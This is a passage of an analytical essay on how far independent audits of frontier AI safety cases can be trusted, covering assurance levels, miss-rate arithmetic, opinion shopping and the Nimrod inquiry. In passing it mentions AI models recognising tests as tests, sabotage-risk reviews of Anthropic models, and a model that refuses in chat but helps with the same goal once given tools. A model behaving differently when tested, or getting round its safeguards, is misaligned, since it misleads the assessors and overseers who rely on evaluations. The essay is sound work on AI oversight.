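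At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, check most or all aspects of the safety case, and confirm that customers are using the model the auditors examined. These checks can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its best results. But the auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could miss a training run that the company never disclosed.

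AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the auditors can account for the company's computing power. It could still fail if someone had compromised the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 would serve that party, which might be a rival government checking compliance with an agreement. It is supposed to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though a new method of evasion might still work.

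The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. No assessment published in 2026 appears to have claimed a level. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* says AAL-1 matches existing practice, in which outsiders do limited testing and have restricted access.

Barrett's team spent three months reviewing DeepMind's case, but the review would not reach even AAL-1 because it relied on public text. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and confidential evidence. But METR was estimating how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which is a much narrower task than auditing the company's safety.

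Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from demand for longer and more expensive audits. One author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he describes AVERI as a think tank that is not seeking corporate customers, and expects accounting firms, testing firms or startups to do most of the auditing. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also mentions plans for some audit pilots.

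A more substantial doubt is whether audits at the higher levels would find as much as the levels' names suggest. The levels rank audits by time, access and method, on the assumption that more of each will reveal more flaws. That is plausible for fraud and carelessness, which leave traces in records, but less clear for how the models behave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is hard to learn much from tests about how a model will behave outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become noisier as the scope widens from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. An AAL-3 auditor could have access to everything in the company and still depend on tests that predict behaviour poorly.

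The levels also combine depth with breadth, because the higher ones are supposed to give confidence about the whole company. If an assessor spent a year on one model with full access to its internals, their opinion on that model would be well founded but would not clearly fit any of the levels.

### How far a favourable opinion should move a reader

A reader usually has some idea of how likely a safety case is to be sound before any assessor looks at it. How much a favourable opinion should add to the reader's confidence depends on the miss rate, the probability that the assessor gives a favourable opinion on a case with a serious flaw.

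Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 80 out of 100 safety cases are sound and 20 have a serious flaw, and that the assessor never objects to a sound case. With a miss rate of 0.7, the assessor approves all 80 sound cases and 14 of the flawed ones. Of the 94 approved cases, 80 are sound, so a reader who learns that a case was approved should be about 85% confident in it. This is only slightly better than the 80% the reader started with. The general formula is:

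P(sound | favourable) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

Here p is the reader's confidence before the opinion and m is the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Flawed cases approved, out of 20 | Confidence after a favourable opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | about 85% |
| 0.4 | 8 | about 91% |
| 0.1 | 2 | about 98% |

The improvement looks larger when measured as the chance of a serious flaw, which falls from 20% to about 15%, 9% or 2%. For a catastrophic risk, this is the figure that matters. If the miss rate were 1, the assessor would approve everything and the opinion would be worthless. The result also depends on the reader's initial confidence. With a miss rate of 0.4, a reader who started at 50% would reach about 71%.

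Real assessors sometimes object to sound cases too. If an assessor with a miss rate of 0.4 wrongly rejected one sound case in five, it would approve 64 sound cases and 8 flawed ones, and confidence after approval would be about 89%. It would also reject 16 sound cases and 12 flawed ones. More than half the rejected cases would be sound, so an unfavourable opinion is not proof of a flaw either.

Assessors are better at finding some flaws than others, and a single miss rate doesn't show the difference. Suppose that 15 of the 20 flawed cases contain ordinary mistakes and five depend on deliberate concealment. An AAL-1 auditor might miss a tenth of the mistakes and all of the concealment. On average, it would approve 1.5 cases with mistakes and five with concealment, and confidence after approval would be about 92%. But concealment would account for more than three quarters of the flawed cases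 it approved, so the opinion should give almost no reassurance to someone who worries mainly about a dishonest developer.

The formula is hard to use mainly because nobody knows the miss rate of any AI assessor. Accountants have a related concept, "engagement risk", the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material error, but they seldom put a number on it. For AI, researchers could estimate the miss rate roughly by planting flaws in practice safety cases and counting how many the assessors find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would show whether the auditors are consistent, but they could all be missing the same flaw, a problem that gets worse when readers combine several opinions on one case.

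### When the developer refuses access

Under ISA 705, an auditor whose client withholds evidence first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally informs the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. For example, an assessor who is refused access to a data centre might establish the same facts from power and computing records, in which case the refusal need not affect the opinion.

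If the auditor cannot get the evidence another way, it considers what the missing evidence might have shown. If an undetected error could be material but contained, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If the error could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The report must explain why the evidence was unavailable. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors it found that would have changed the opinion.

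A company's refusal to cooperate does not by itself lead to an adverse opinion, which requires enough evidence of an error. Brundage and colleagues go further by recommending that AI auditors draw "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal, and they cite this standard as established practice. The standard supports withholding a favourable opinion after a refusal, but it doesn't permit the auditor to declare the company's statements wrong for that reason alone.

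A refusal can still be evidence, and the IAASB lists a company's failure to provide a requested statement as an example. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest developers refuse. Suppose, again as an illustration, that developers refuse a certain kind of access in 10% of sound cases and 30% of flawed ones. A reader who was 80% confident that a case was sound should drop to about 57% after a refusal. If security concerns made both groups refuse equally often, a refusal should not change the reader's confidence, although the assessor would still lack the evidence that access would have provided.

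A developer can avoid openly refusing access by agreeing a narrow scope at the start. An assessor hired only to run tests through an interface can complete every agreed step without being denied anything. The IAASB partly addresses this problem by requiring accountants to consider, before they accept limited assurance work, whether they will have access to the evidence and whether the work has a rational purpose. Readers can protect themselves by checking what the scope excludes. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list the exclusions and explain whether they resulted from lack of money, irrelevance or denial of access.

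An assessor's withdrawal can also be less visible in AI than in financial auditing. If a company has to publish audited accounts, investors will notice the gap when its auditor withdraws, but an assessor may withdraw from a voluntary AI assessment without the public ever knowing that the assessment had started.

Restrictions on publication, such as Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment, are a separate problem because they limit what readers can check, not what the assessor can conclude.

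### When an opinion expires

An accountant has no duty to carry out further checks after the date of the report. An opinion on a process covers only the period the accountant examined and gives no assurance that the process will keep working. This limitation is manageable for annual accounts because last year's sales do not change, but an AI company can change a model's instructions, tools or safety filters in an afternoon.

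Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people use the model. The auditor would define in advance what kinds of change require a new assessment. If such a change occurred, the opinion would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed it. Aviation and information security already have versions of this.

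It is hard to decide which changes to a model matter. Accountants can use a sum of money as a threshold, but assessors have no agreed equivalent for a model that has become somewhat better at programming. Assessors could not keep up if every small update cancelled an opinion, but if only a new model name cancelled it, a developer could make a series of small improvements until the original assessment no longer described the product.

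Different parts of an assessment also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, doing separate reviews after events such as a training run, release or serious incident, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems continuously. Parts of an opinion that covers all of these may therefore be out of date while the rest is still current.

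An opinion can also lose its basis while the model stays the same. In August, for example, Anthropic discovered the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A rule that required review only when the model changed would not have prompted METR to revisit its March opinion. The developer would also have to report incidents it discovers later, and the assessor would need time and permission to reconsider its opinion.

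Once an opinion expires, readers should rely on it less, and perhaps go back to roughly the confidence they would have had without it, but expiry does not mean that the model has become dangerous.

### What boards, regulators and insurers can do with an opinion

An opinion is most useful to a board if the board decides beforehand how to respond to each possible conclusion. Homewood and colleagues describe three responses when a review finds that a company has not followed its safety framework. The company could carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. A board that has chosen its response in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result just before a launch.

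Directors can also use the type of conclusion to decide what to ask. After a qualified opinion, they can ask whether the release would be safe without the part of the argument that failed. After a disclaimer, they should ask management what it withheld and why. Under ISA 705, an auditor who expects to modify an opinion has to tell the board the reasons and the proposed wording. A similar practice for AI would let directors see the assessor's objections directly, rather than hear about them from managers who want to release the model.

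A regulator first has to check whether the opinion addresses the legal question. An opinion that a company followed its own framework shows that the company met a legal standard only if the law adopts that framework. The regulator could also set a minimum assurance level for each kind of decision, and require access to the full report where the public sees only a summary. Governments are still working out what to ask for. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

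An insurer needs to turn the opinion into a price. To continue the illustration, suppose that a model with a flawed safety case has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and a model with a sound case has none. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the insurer would pay an average of $2 million a year. A favourable opinion with a miss rate of 0.4 would reduce this to about $0.9 million, and one with a miss rate of 0.1 to about $0.24 million. Even the smaller reduction, about $1.1 million a year, is roughly equal to the lowest estimate for the cost of an AAL-2 audit. But an insurer can't calculate the discount without knowing the miss rate, and very rare disasters won't produce enough claims to estimate that rate.

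Other AI developers may also use these opinions. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Evidence that a competitor is following its safety framework could make these companies less inclined to cut corners to keep up.

A bare pass is of little use to any of these readers. It could mean that an assessor spent three weeks testing a model or several months examining the company. In the illustration above, the first might support 85% confidence and the second 98%. A bare pass also omits the criteria, the exclusions, the date and any reservations. The IAASB does not let accountants report with a symbol alone, and requires a written report to be readily available wherever the symbol appears.

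AI companies have more freedom over how deep a review goes and what they disclose about it. Apart from no disclosure, the least demanding option that Homewood and colleagues consider is to acknowledge that a review took place, which a company could do even if the review went badly. NPR reports that six large technology companies promised the White House in September to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording alone sets no minimum depth, so a company could satisfy it with a few weeks of tests through an interface.

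## Opinions that rest on other opinions

Some of the favourable opinions on an AI system may depend on others. One assessor might read another's review and agree with it. Another might treat a narrow finding as settled and base a wider conclusion on it. In both cases, the number of favourable opinions can grow faster than the evidence behind them.

### Endorsing a review and building on one

Readers can mistake an endorsement of a review for a second opinion on the developer's case. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report "among the first AAL-1 audits". This label describes how deeply METR looked and adds no information about whether Claude Opus 4 was safe. Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR, although being listed does not imply agreement with every claim.

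An endorsement can still justify more confidence if it shows that the first assessor is careful. In the earlier illustration, 80 of 100 safety cases are sound. Suppose a reader thinks the assessor is equally likely to be careful, with a miss rate of 0.4, or to approve everything. The average miss rate is then 0.7, so a favourable opinion raises the reader's confidence from 80% to 85%. If a trustworthy endorser establishes that the assessor is careful, that confidence can rise to 91%. But the endorser would need to know how the assessor works, perhaps from its record on cases with known flaws. An endorser who has read only the published review can't establish this, because a careless assessor can also write a well-presented report.

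Official recognition of an assessor has the same limitation. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares proposals for government-licensed AI verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. The government had certified the agencies, which gave their highest rating to packages of loans that turned out to be much riskier than the rating implied. Scholl mainly blames the agencies' incentives, but the example also shows that the government's approval of a rater was little evidence of how risky any particular package of loans was.

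An opinion can also support a broader one. Suppose a tester reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A reviewer cites the report in a favourable opinion on the safety case, an auditor cites that opinion as evidence that the company manages its risks well, and a regulator relies on the audit. The auditor's claim is much broader than the tester's, but only the tester has examined the model.

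An auditor's confidence should usually fall as the claim widens. For example, a conclusion about a company might require five narrower opinions to be right, each with a 90% chance of being right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are right is 59%. It could be as low as 50% or as high as 90%, depending on how often the errors coincide. An auditor who applies the 90% to the whole company assumes that the five opinions are always right or wrong together.

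Audits of whether a company follows its safety case are especially exposed to this problem, because they start from somebody else's decision to accept the case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, quotes a former railway inspector who complained to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A company could pass such an audit by following a bad safety case.

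### Blind spots that assessors share

Safety analysts usually give the combined judgement of several experts more weight than the judgement of one. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, question whether the extra confidence is justified. The answer depends largely on whether the experts would miss the same things.

A shared blind spot is a flaw that every assessor in a group would miss, because all rely on the same evidence, method or assumption. The earlier formula for a single opinion can be extended to allow for one:

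P(sound | n favourable) = p / (p + (1 − p)(s + (1 − s)qⁿ))

Here p is the reader's initial confidence that the case is sound, and n is the number of favourable opinions. If a case is flawed, s is the probability that its flaw lies in the shared blind spot. For any other flaw, q is the probability that a given assessor misses it. The formula assumes the assessors' errors on these other flaws are independent.

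Suppose again that 80 out of 100 cases are sound, and let s be 0.5 and q be 0.4. Of the 20 flawed cases, ten have a flaw that no assessor in the group can see. The first assessor approves all ten, along with four of the other ten, which gives the overall miss rate of 0.7 used above. A second assessor would catch more than half of those four, and a third would catch more than half of the rest, but both would still approve all ten cases in the blind spot.

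| Favourable opinions | Flawed cases that every assessor approves, out of 20 | Correct confidence | Confidence if the reader treats the opinions as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 89% | 99% |

No number of further opinions would raise the reader's confidence that there is no serious flaw above 89%. The last column wrongly multiplies the miss rate of 0.7 by itself once for each extra opinion, as though each assessor had a fresh chance of catching every flaw. A reader who made this mistake would put the chance of a serious flaw at about 8% after three opinions, when it is about 12%, and at 0.7% after ten, when it is about 11%.

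Two assessors with the same miss rate of 0.7 but no shared blind spot would raise the reader's confidence to 89.1%, whereas assessors who share the blind spot could not raise it above 88.9%, however many there were. A developer that wants to persuade a sceptical reader would therefore do better to find one assessor with a different source of evidence than to commission many similar reviews.

The numbers are invented, and in practice some assessors will share only part of a blind spot. It is also hard to estimate s. Agreement among assessors does not show that s is low, because assessors who all miss the same flaw will also agree. In AI, a plausible shared blind spot is reliance on tests that a model can recognise as tests, which could mislead ten assessors in the same way.

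Assessors can also become less independent by reading each other's work. Before METR (2026) completed its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of a review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The draft may have improved METR's opinion by alerting it to problems it would otherwise have missed. But it also makes agreement between the two reviews less informative than if each team had reached its view alone. Assessors can keep some of both benefits by recording their own concerns before reading anyone else's, as the members of Barrett's team did among themselves.

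### When a sound opinion covers the wrong thing

A narrow opinion can be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways these abstraction errors arise.

They call the first "portfolio blindness". A frontier developer has many systems, including research models, early versions for partners, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An assessor might correctly find that the main product is well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. The finding becomes misleading when somebody treats the main product as typical.

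"Configuration drift" affects opinions about a single model. A company might change the model's instructions, tools or filters, or change the rules that decide which model answers which user, perhaps for only some customers. Anyone who builds on an earlier opinion needs to establish that the assessor tested the configuration customers use, and that the company has not altered it since.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional safety". For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with the same goal once other software connects it to tools and has it work through a long series of steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. An opinion on a component, whether favourable or unfavourable, therefore doesn't establish how risky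 the whole system is.

The fourth error, "boundary mismatch", concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored models exposed. A thief who copied a model could run it without the company's filters and monitoring. Those safeguards would then no longer give much protection, even if an opinion had accurately found that they work. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

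Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance, to prevent abstraction errors. Knowing who wrote a document, and what incentives they had, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. Few organisations have all the skills needed for such a broad audit, so Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to bring in subcontractors. The company-wide opinion would then rest on several narrower ones, and the lead auditor would have to check how they fit together. Simply collecting favourable reports from a security firm, a testing group and a governance consultant could reproduce the same abstraction errors.

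### How the wording grows stronger

People who pass on an opinion tend to shorten it, and can easily drop its qualifications. Descriptions of the reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report are a small example. METR described its work as "an external review". Anthropic's online announcement of the report linked to an "internal review" by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an "independent review" by METR. An online commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, then said that Anthropic had "two independent reviews", one of them by an internal team.

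"External" means only that METR is outside the company, while the stronger word "independent" implies that it is also free from the company's influence. That may be true of METR, but the commentary also called Anthropic's own employees independent. It disclosed that one team was internal, so an attentive reader could spot the problem, but anyone who remembered only the phrase would count one independent review too many.

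Coverage of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows a different change. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but recorded two major disagreements about the evidence. The headline of a machine-written digest, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, suggests that METR investigated the risk and made its own finding. The text below it is more accurate because it says METR generally agreed with Anthropic and mentions the disagreements. These are minor outlets, and two examples do not show how often this happens.

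An assessor's findings often reach the press through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often omit details of outside assessors' methods and sometimes do not name the assessors.

Suppose an assessor writes that it failed to get past a model's safeguards in two weeks of attempts through the public interface. The developer's system card might then report that outside experts tested the safeguards and found no serious weakness, and a newspaper might report that independent experts had found the model safe. The time limit, the limited access and the narrow question would have been lost without anyone lying. If another assessor relied on the system card or the newspaper instead of the original report, it could base its own opinion on a stronger claim than the first assessor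 made.

### Public conclusions from private evidence

Even a reader who finds the original report may be unable to see the evidence for its conclusions. This is the "evidence-laundering" that Shlegeris described. When an assessor reports a specific private fact, readers mainly have to trust that it is reporting honestly. When it reports only that private evidence made the risk look low, they also have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

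The private material can belong to the company or to the assessor. Shlegeris classifies METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as protecting the company's secrets. He classifies tests of dangerous abilities by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as cases where assessors withhold their own material, presumably because developers could otherwise prepare their models for the tests. An opinion can depend on both kinds of material, for example if a reviewer uses secret test results to interpret confidential company records. A second assessor with only the published documents could check neither the results nor the records.

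Assessors also choose what to publish, and later readers cannot recover what they leave out. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to the companies' redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing these choices helps readers. But another assessor who relied on the published report would not know what the omitted claims were. METR wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

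In the Opus 4.6 review, METR tried to mark where nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. A later assessor can at least see from such markings which conclusions it would have to take on trust.

Assessors could avoid the problem by using only public evidence, but then they would have to decide how to interpret a company's silence. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies. It initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible to them. If an assessor instead makes its best guess, a company with unusually weak security is better off not disclosing it.

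### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel, probably from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, explained how three organisations had worked on the safety case without dealing with the risk of fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified that risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

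BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the case. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the hot pipe, listed as Hazard H73. Often it recommended only unspecified "further work". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the others the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

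The Ministry of Defence brought in QinetiQ, a technology company once part of the ministry, as independent adviser. QinetiQ never clarified what this role required. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. Sengupta (2009), in *'Lamentable' failures led to Nimrod crash that killed 14*, quotes Haddon-Cave's criticism that QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

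The ministry's project team, which was the customer, did not read the reports carefully either, and it left a relatively junior employee to manage the work without adequate supervision. The team accepted BAE Systems' work and then classified the remaining hazards itself, rating hazard H73 "Tolerable" although nobody had properly assessed it.

Haddon-Cave criticises the three organisations mainly for what they failed to do, so readers have to infer some of what each assumed about the others. BAE Systems' references to further work suggest that it left the open hazards for others to resolve. QinetiQ and the project team left the handover meetings with a false sense of security about what BAE Systems had done. The project team may also have been reassured by QinetiQ's signature, which would have been reasonable if QinetiQ had read the reports before signing.

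Haddon-Cave found that they also shared a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, he thought BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer cared more about delivering an impressive set of reports on time than about their content, partly because of this belief. Even after a similar pipe ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, they did not deal with the danger.

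Additional reviewers who shared the belief might have been just as complacent. QinetiQ's failure was simpler, because it signed without reading the reports. The reports recorded the open hazards, so a reader with no special data could have found them. QinetiQ would have approved almost anything this way, which means its miss rate was close to 1. Its signature provided almost no evidence of safety, although it made the process look independently checked.

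In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call this kind of problem "probative blindness", which occurs when an activity gives people more confidence in safety than is justified by what it adds to their knowledge of real problems. They argue that regulators typically assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would also reveal danger. QinetiQ's sign-off could demonstrate safety on paper but had little chance of revealing danger. Rae and Alexander developed the idea from four major accidents, so their study cannot show how common the problem is, and hindsight makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

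Nimrod is an extreme comparison for AI. METR's detailed objections show that it reads the reports it reviews, and its exchanges with Anthropic have led to changes in those reports. The closer parallel to Nimrod is anyone who relies on a review like METR's without reading it.

### When another layer adds evidence

Safety-critical industries often deliberately use several layers of assurance. One group makes the case for safety, an independent group challenges it, and a third considers the work of both before deciding. The Nimrod arrangement looked much like this, and it might have worked if QinetiQ had read the reports and refused to sign. An extra layer can therefore be useful even without new evidence, if it does work that an earlier layer skipped.

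New data can do more, because it can reveal flaws that careful reading would not. In the illustration above, the first assessor approved ten flawed cases in the shared blind spot and four others. Suppose a second assessor has data that exposes the flaws in six of those ten cases, but finds no other flaws. Eight flawed cases would still be approved, and the reader's confidence would rise to about 91%. This specialist would help more than any number of general reviewers who shared the blind spot.

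When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, it could supplement Anthropic's evidence with its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR also had earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on. A reviewer who only checked whether Anthropic had summarised its survey correctly would have lacked both the tests and the earlier research.

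Useful data can also come from people with practical experience of the system. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He recommended that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role in future cases. At an AI company, the equivalent people might be the engineers who run the monitoring system, since they may know about failures that the managers who wrote the safety case never heard about.

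A different method, such as the counter-cases that Barrett's team wrote, can expose problems in the same data. Even a search for a different purpose can expose them, as when Anthropic came across the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

An assessor's findings will have little effect if nobody has to act on them, so a later assessor needs some power to reopen the work, for example by withholding a signature, requiring the developer to answer an objection, or withdrawing an earlier opinion. METR promised a limited version of this in March, when it said it would publish an updated review if Anthropic's final text on Opus 4.6 contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This protects readers if the developer rewrites its report after the assessor has approved it, but the promise did not cover facts that Anthropic discovered later, such as the January incident.

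## Choosing among assessors to get a favourable opinion

A developer can look for an assessor who is likely to approve its safety case, or replace assessors until one does. This is called opinion shopping, and the calculations so far have left it out by treating the assessor as fixed. Researchers have studied opinion shopping mostly in financial auditing and credit rating.

A developer might change assessors for reasons other than shopping for a favourable opinion. It might want a lower price or different expertise, or have good reason to think that the first assessor made a mistake. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) quotes two accounting researchers, Espahbodi and Hendrickson, who accept that some managers seek a second opinion because they want to be right. Other managers already know which answer they want and reward an "agreeable accountant" by hiring them. In both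 cases, an outsider sees only that the company has a new auditor.

### How a developer can shop

The method that leaves the least evidence is to sound out assessors before hiring one. A developer could describe its safety case to four organisations, ask each how it would treat a weak test result, and hire the most lenient one. It would pay for only one review, and no critical report would exist. Companies normally talk to several candidates before hiring, so the assessors might not realise the developer was comparing them for leniency.

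If an assessor is stricter than the developer expected, the developer can replace it. Scholl describes this happening before the 2008 crash. When an employee at a credit rating agency thought a package of loans did not deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. An AI developer may not have to dismiss anyone, because outside reviews are mostly voluntary and it can hire a different assessor for the next model.

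A developer can also seek a favourable opinion from the same assessor by changing the claim to be assessed. An assessor who would reject the claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon might accept that the model scored below a set threshold on four named tests. Choosing the standard has a similar effect, so a developer with a weak safety framework would prefer a review of whether it follows the framework to a review of whether the framework is adequate.

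Timing can also help a company get a favourable opinion. Lennox found that US companies that dismissed their auditors to avoid a bad opinion did so significantly later in the reporting period than companies that dismissed theirs for other reasons. He suggests three explanations: waiting gives the company a better idea of what its current auditor will say, it leaves the new auditor less time to find problems, or it may simply take longer to find an auditor who will comply. An AI developer could also commission the review shortly before giving the model better tools, so that the opinion describes a weaker system than the one customers will use.

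Finally, a developer can commission several reviews and publish only the good ones. In some markets a company can even prevent assessors from writing a bad opinion. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that a bank selling a complicated security could avoid a rating by withholding the information the agency needed. This was not possible with ordinary corporate bonds, which the agencies could rate from public accounts.

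### Why selection misleads when every assessor is honest

In the earlier illustration, where assessors never object to a sound case, one favourable opinion from an assessor with a miss rate of 0.4 raises a reader's confidence from 80% to 91%. Now suppose that a developer whose case has a serious flaw may try up to three such assessors, and publishes only the first favourable opinion. Each assessor has a 0.6 chance of catching the flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three catch it is 0.6³, or about 22%. The developer therefore gets its pass 78% of the time. In general, with k attempts and a miss rate of m, the chance is:

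P(at least one pass | flawed) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

This figure takes the place of the miss rate in the earlier formula for the reader's confidence.

| Assessors the developer may try | Chance that a flawed case gets a pass | Correct confidence after seeing one favourable opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 86% |
| 3 | 78% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

With three attempts, the reader's confidence should be 84%, slightly less than the 85% the reader would get from an assessor with a miss rate of 0.7 whom the developer could not replace. With ten attempts, the reader learns almost nothing from the opinion. Every assessor in this example is honest and as careful as the others. The reader's mistake is to treat a selected opinion as the only one the developer sought.

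Unfavourable opinions that the reader never sees can matter more than the favourable one. Suppose, more realistically, that assessors also object to one sound case in five. A reader who sees a single favourable opinion, and knows there were no others, should be about 89% confident that the case is sound. If the reader then learns that two other assessors rejected the same case, that confidence should fall to about 47%.

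These false alarms also give honest developers a reason to seek a second opinion. A developer with a sound case has a one in five chance of being wrongly rejected, and it would be unreasonable to make that rejection final. Readers could interpret a second opinion fairly if they also saw the first, so disclosure is a natural remedy.

Sounding out assessors before hiring one can mislead readers in a similar way, even with a single review. Suppose that three assessors have miss rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A reader who thinks the developer chose at random should use the average, 0.4, and be 91% confident in the safety case after a favourable opinion. If developers can tell who is lenient and always hire the assessor with a miss rate of 0.7, the reader should be only 85% confident. The developer would have no rejected reviews to disclose, because it commissioned only one review.

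Having assessors who think differently helps a reader who sees all their opinions. If the developer can choose which opinion to publish, it benefits from the same variety, because one assessor may miss an objection that another would raise. Three assessors who always agreed would give the developer no advantage from shopping, since its chance of a pass would stay at 40% however many of them it tried.

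Shopping by some developers also reduces readers' confidence in developers who do not shop. Suppose readers believe that half of the developers with flawed cases would try up to three assessors and the other half would accept the first answer. Readers' confidence in a case after a favourable opinion should then be about 87%, even if its developer went to only one assessor. To raise that to 91%, the developer would have to convince readers that it had not gone to any others.

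### Why complexity makes shopping pay

Companies that issue bonds and other securities have paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s, but the inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 crash came later. This conflict of interest therefore cannot by itself explain the timing of the inflated ratings. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) proposed that the missing factor was complexity.

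In their theory, each agency's estimate of a security's value may be too high or too low, but its errors cancel out on average. The issuer sees the estimates and chooses which to publish. If it publishes the highest, investors see a figure that is biased upward, even though no agency was biased.

The size of this bias depends on how far the estimates differ. If three agencies score a security from 0 to 100 and their errors follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of one point, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 points too high. With typical errors of ten points, it will be about 8.5 points too high. Agencies nearly agree on a simple security, so shopping gains the issuer almost nothing. The issuer does better to publish every rating, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. For a sufficiently complex security, the issuer gains more by hiding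 the low ratings than by reassuring investors.

Shopping for ratings works only if some investors take the published rating at face value. If everyone knew how many ratings an issuer had obtained and corrected for the selection, publishing the highest one would bring no advantage on average. Becker and Milbourn describe a related model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in which agencies inflate ratings more as the share of trusting investors grows. In both models, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse.

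Safety cases for AI look more like the complex securities. Two competent assessors should agree on whether a company keeps its test logs, but they could easily disagree on whether a model behaved well because it noticed the test, or on how much four overlapping arguments support one conclusion. Barrett's team found the probabilities in DeepMind's case too subjective to publish as point estimates, which suggests a second team could have reached noticeably different probabilities. If models become harder to assess, opinions will probably diverge more, and developers will have more to gain by choosing among assessors.

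### Companies that change their auditors

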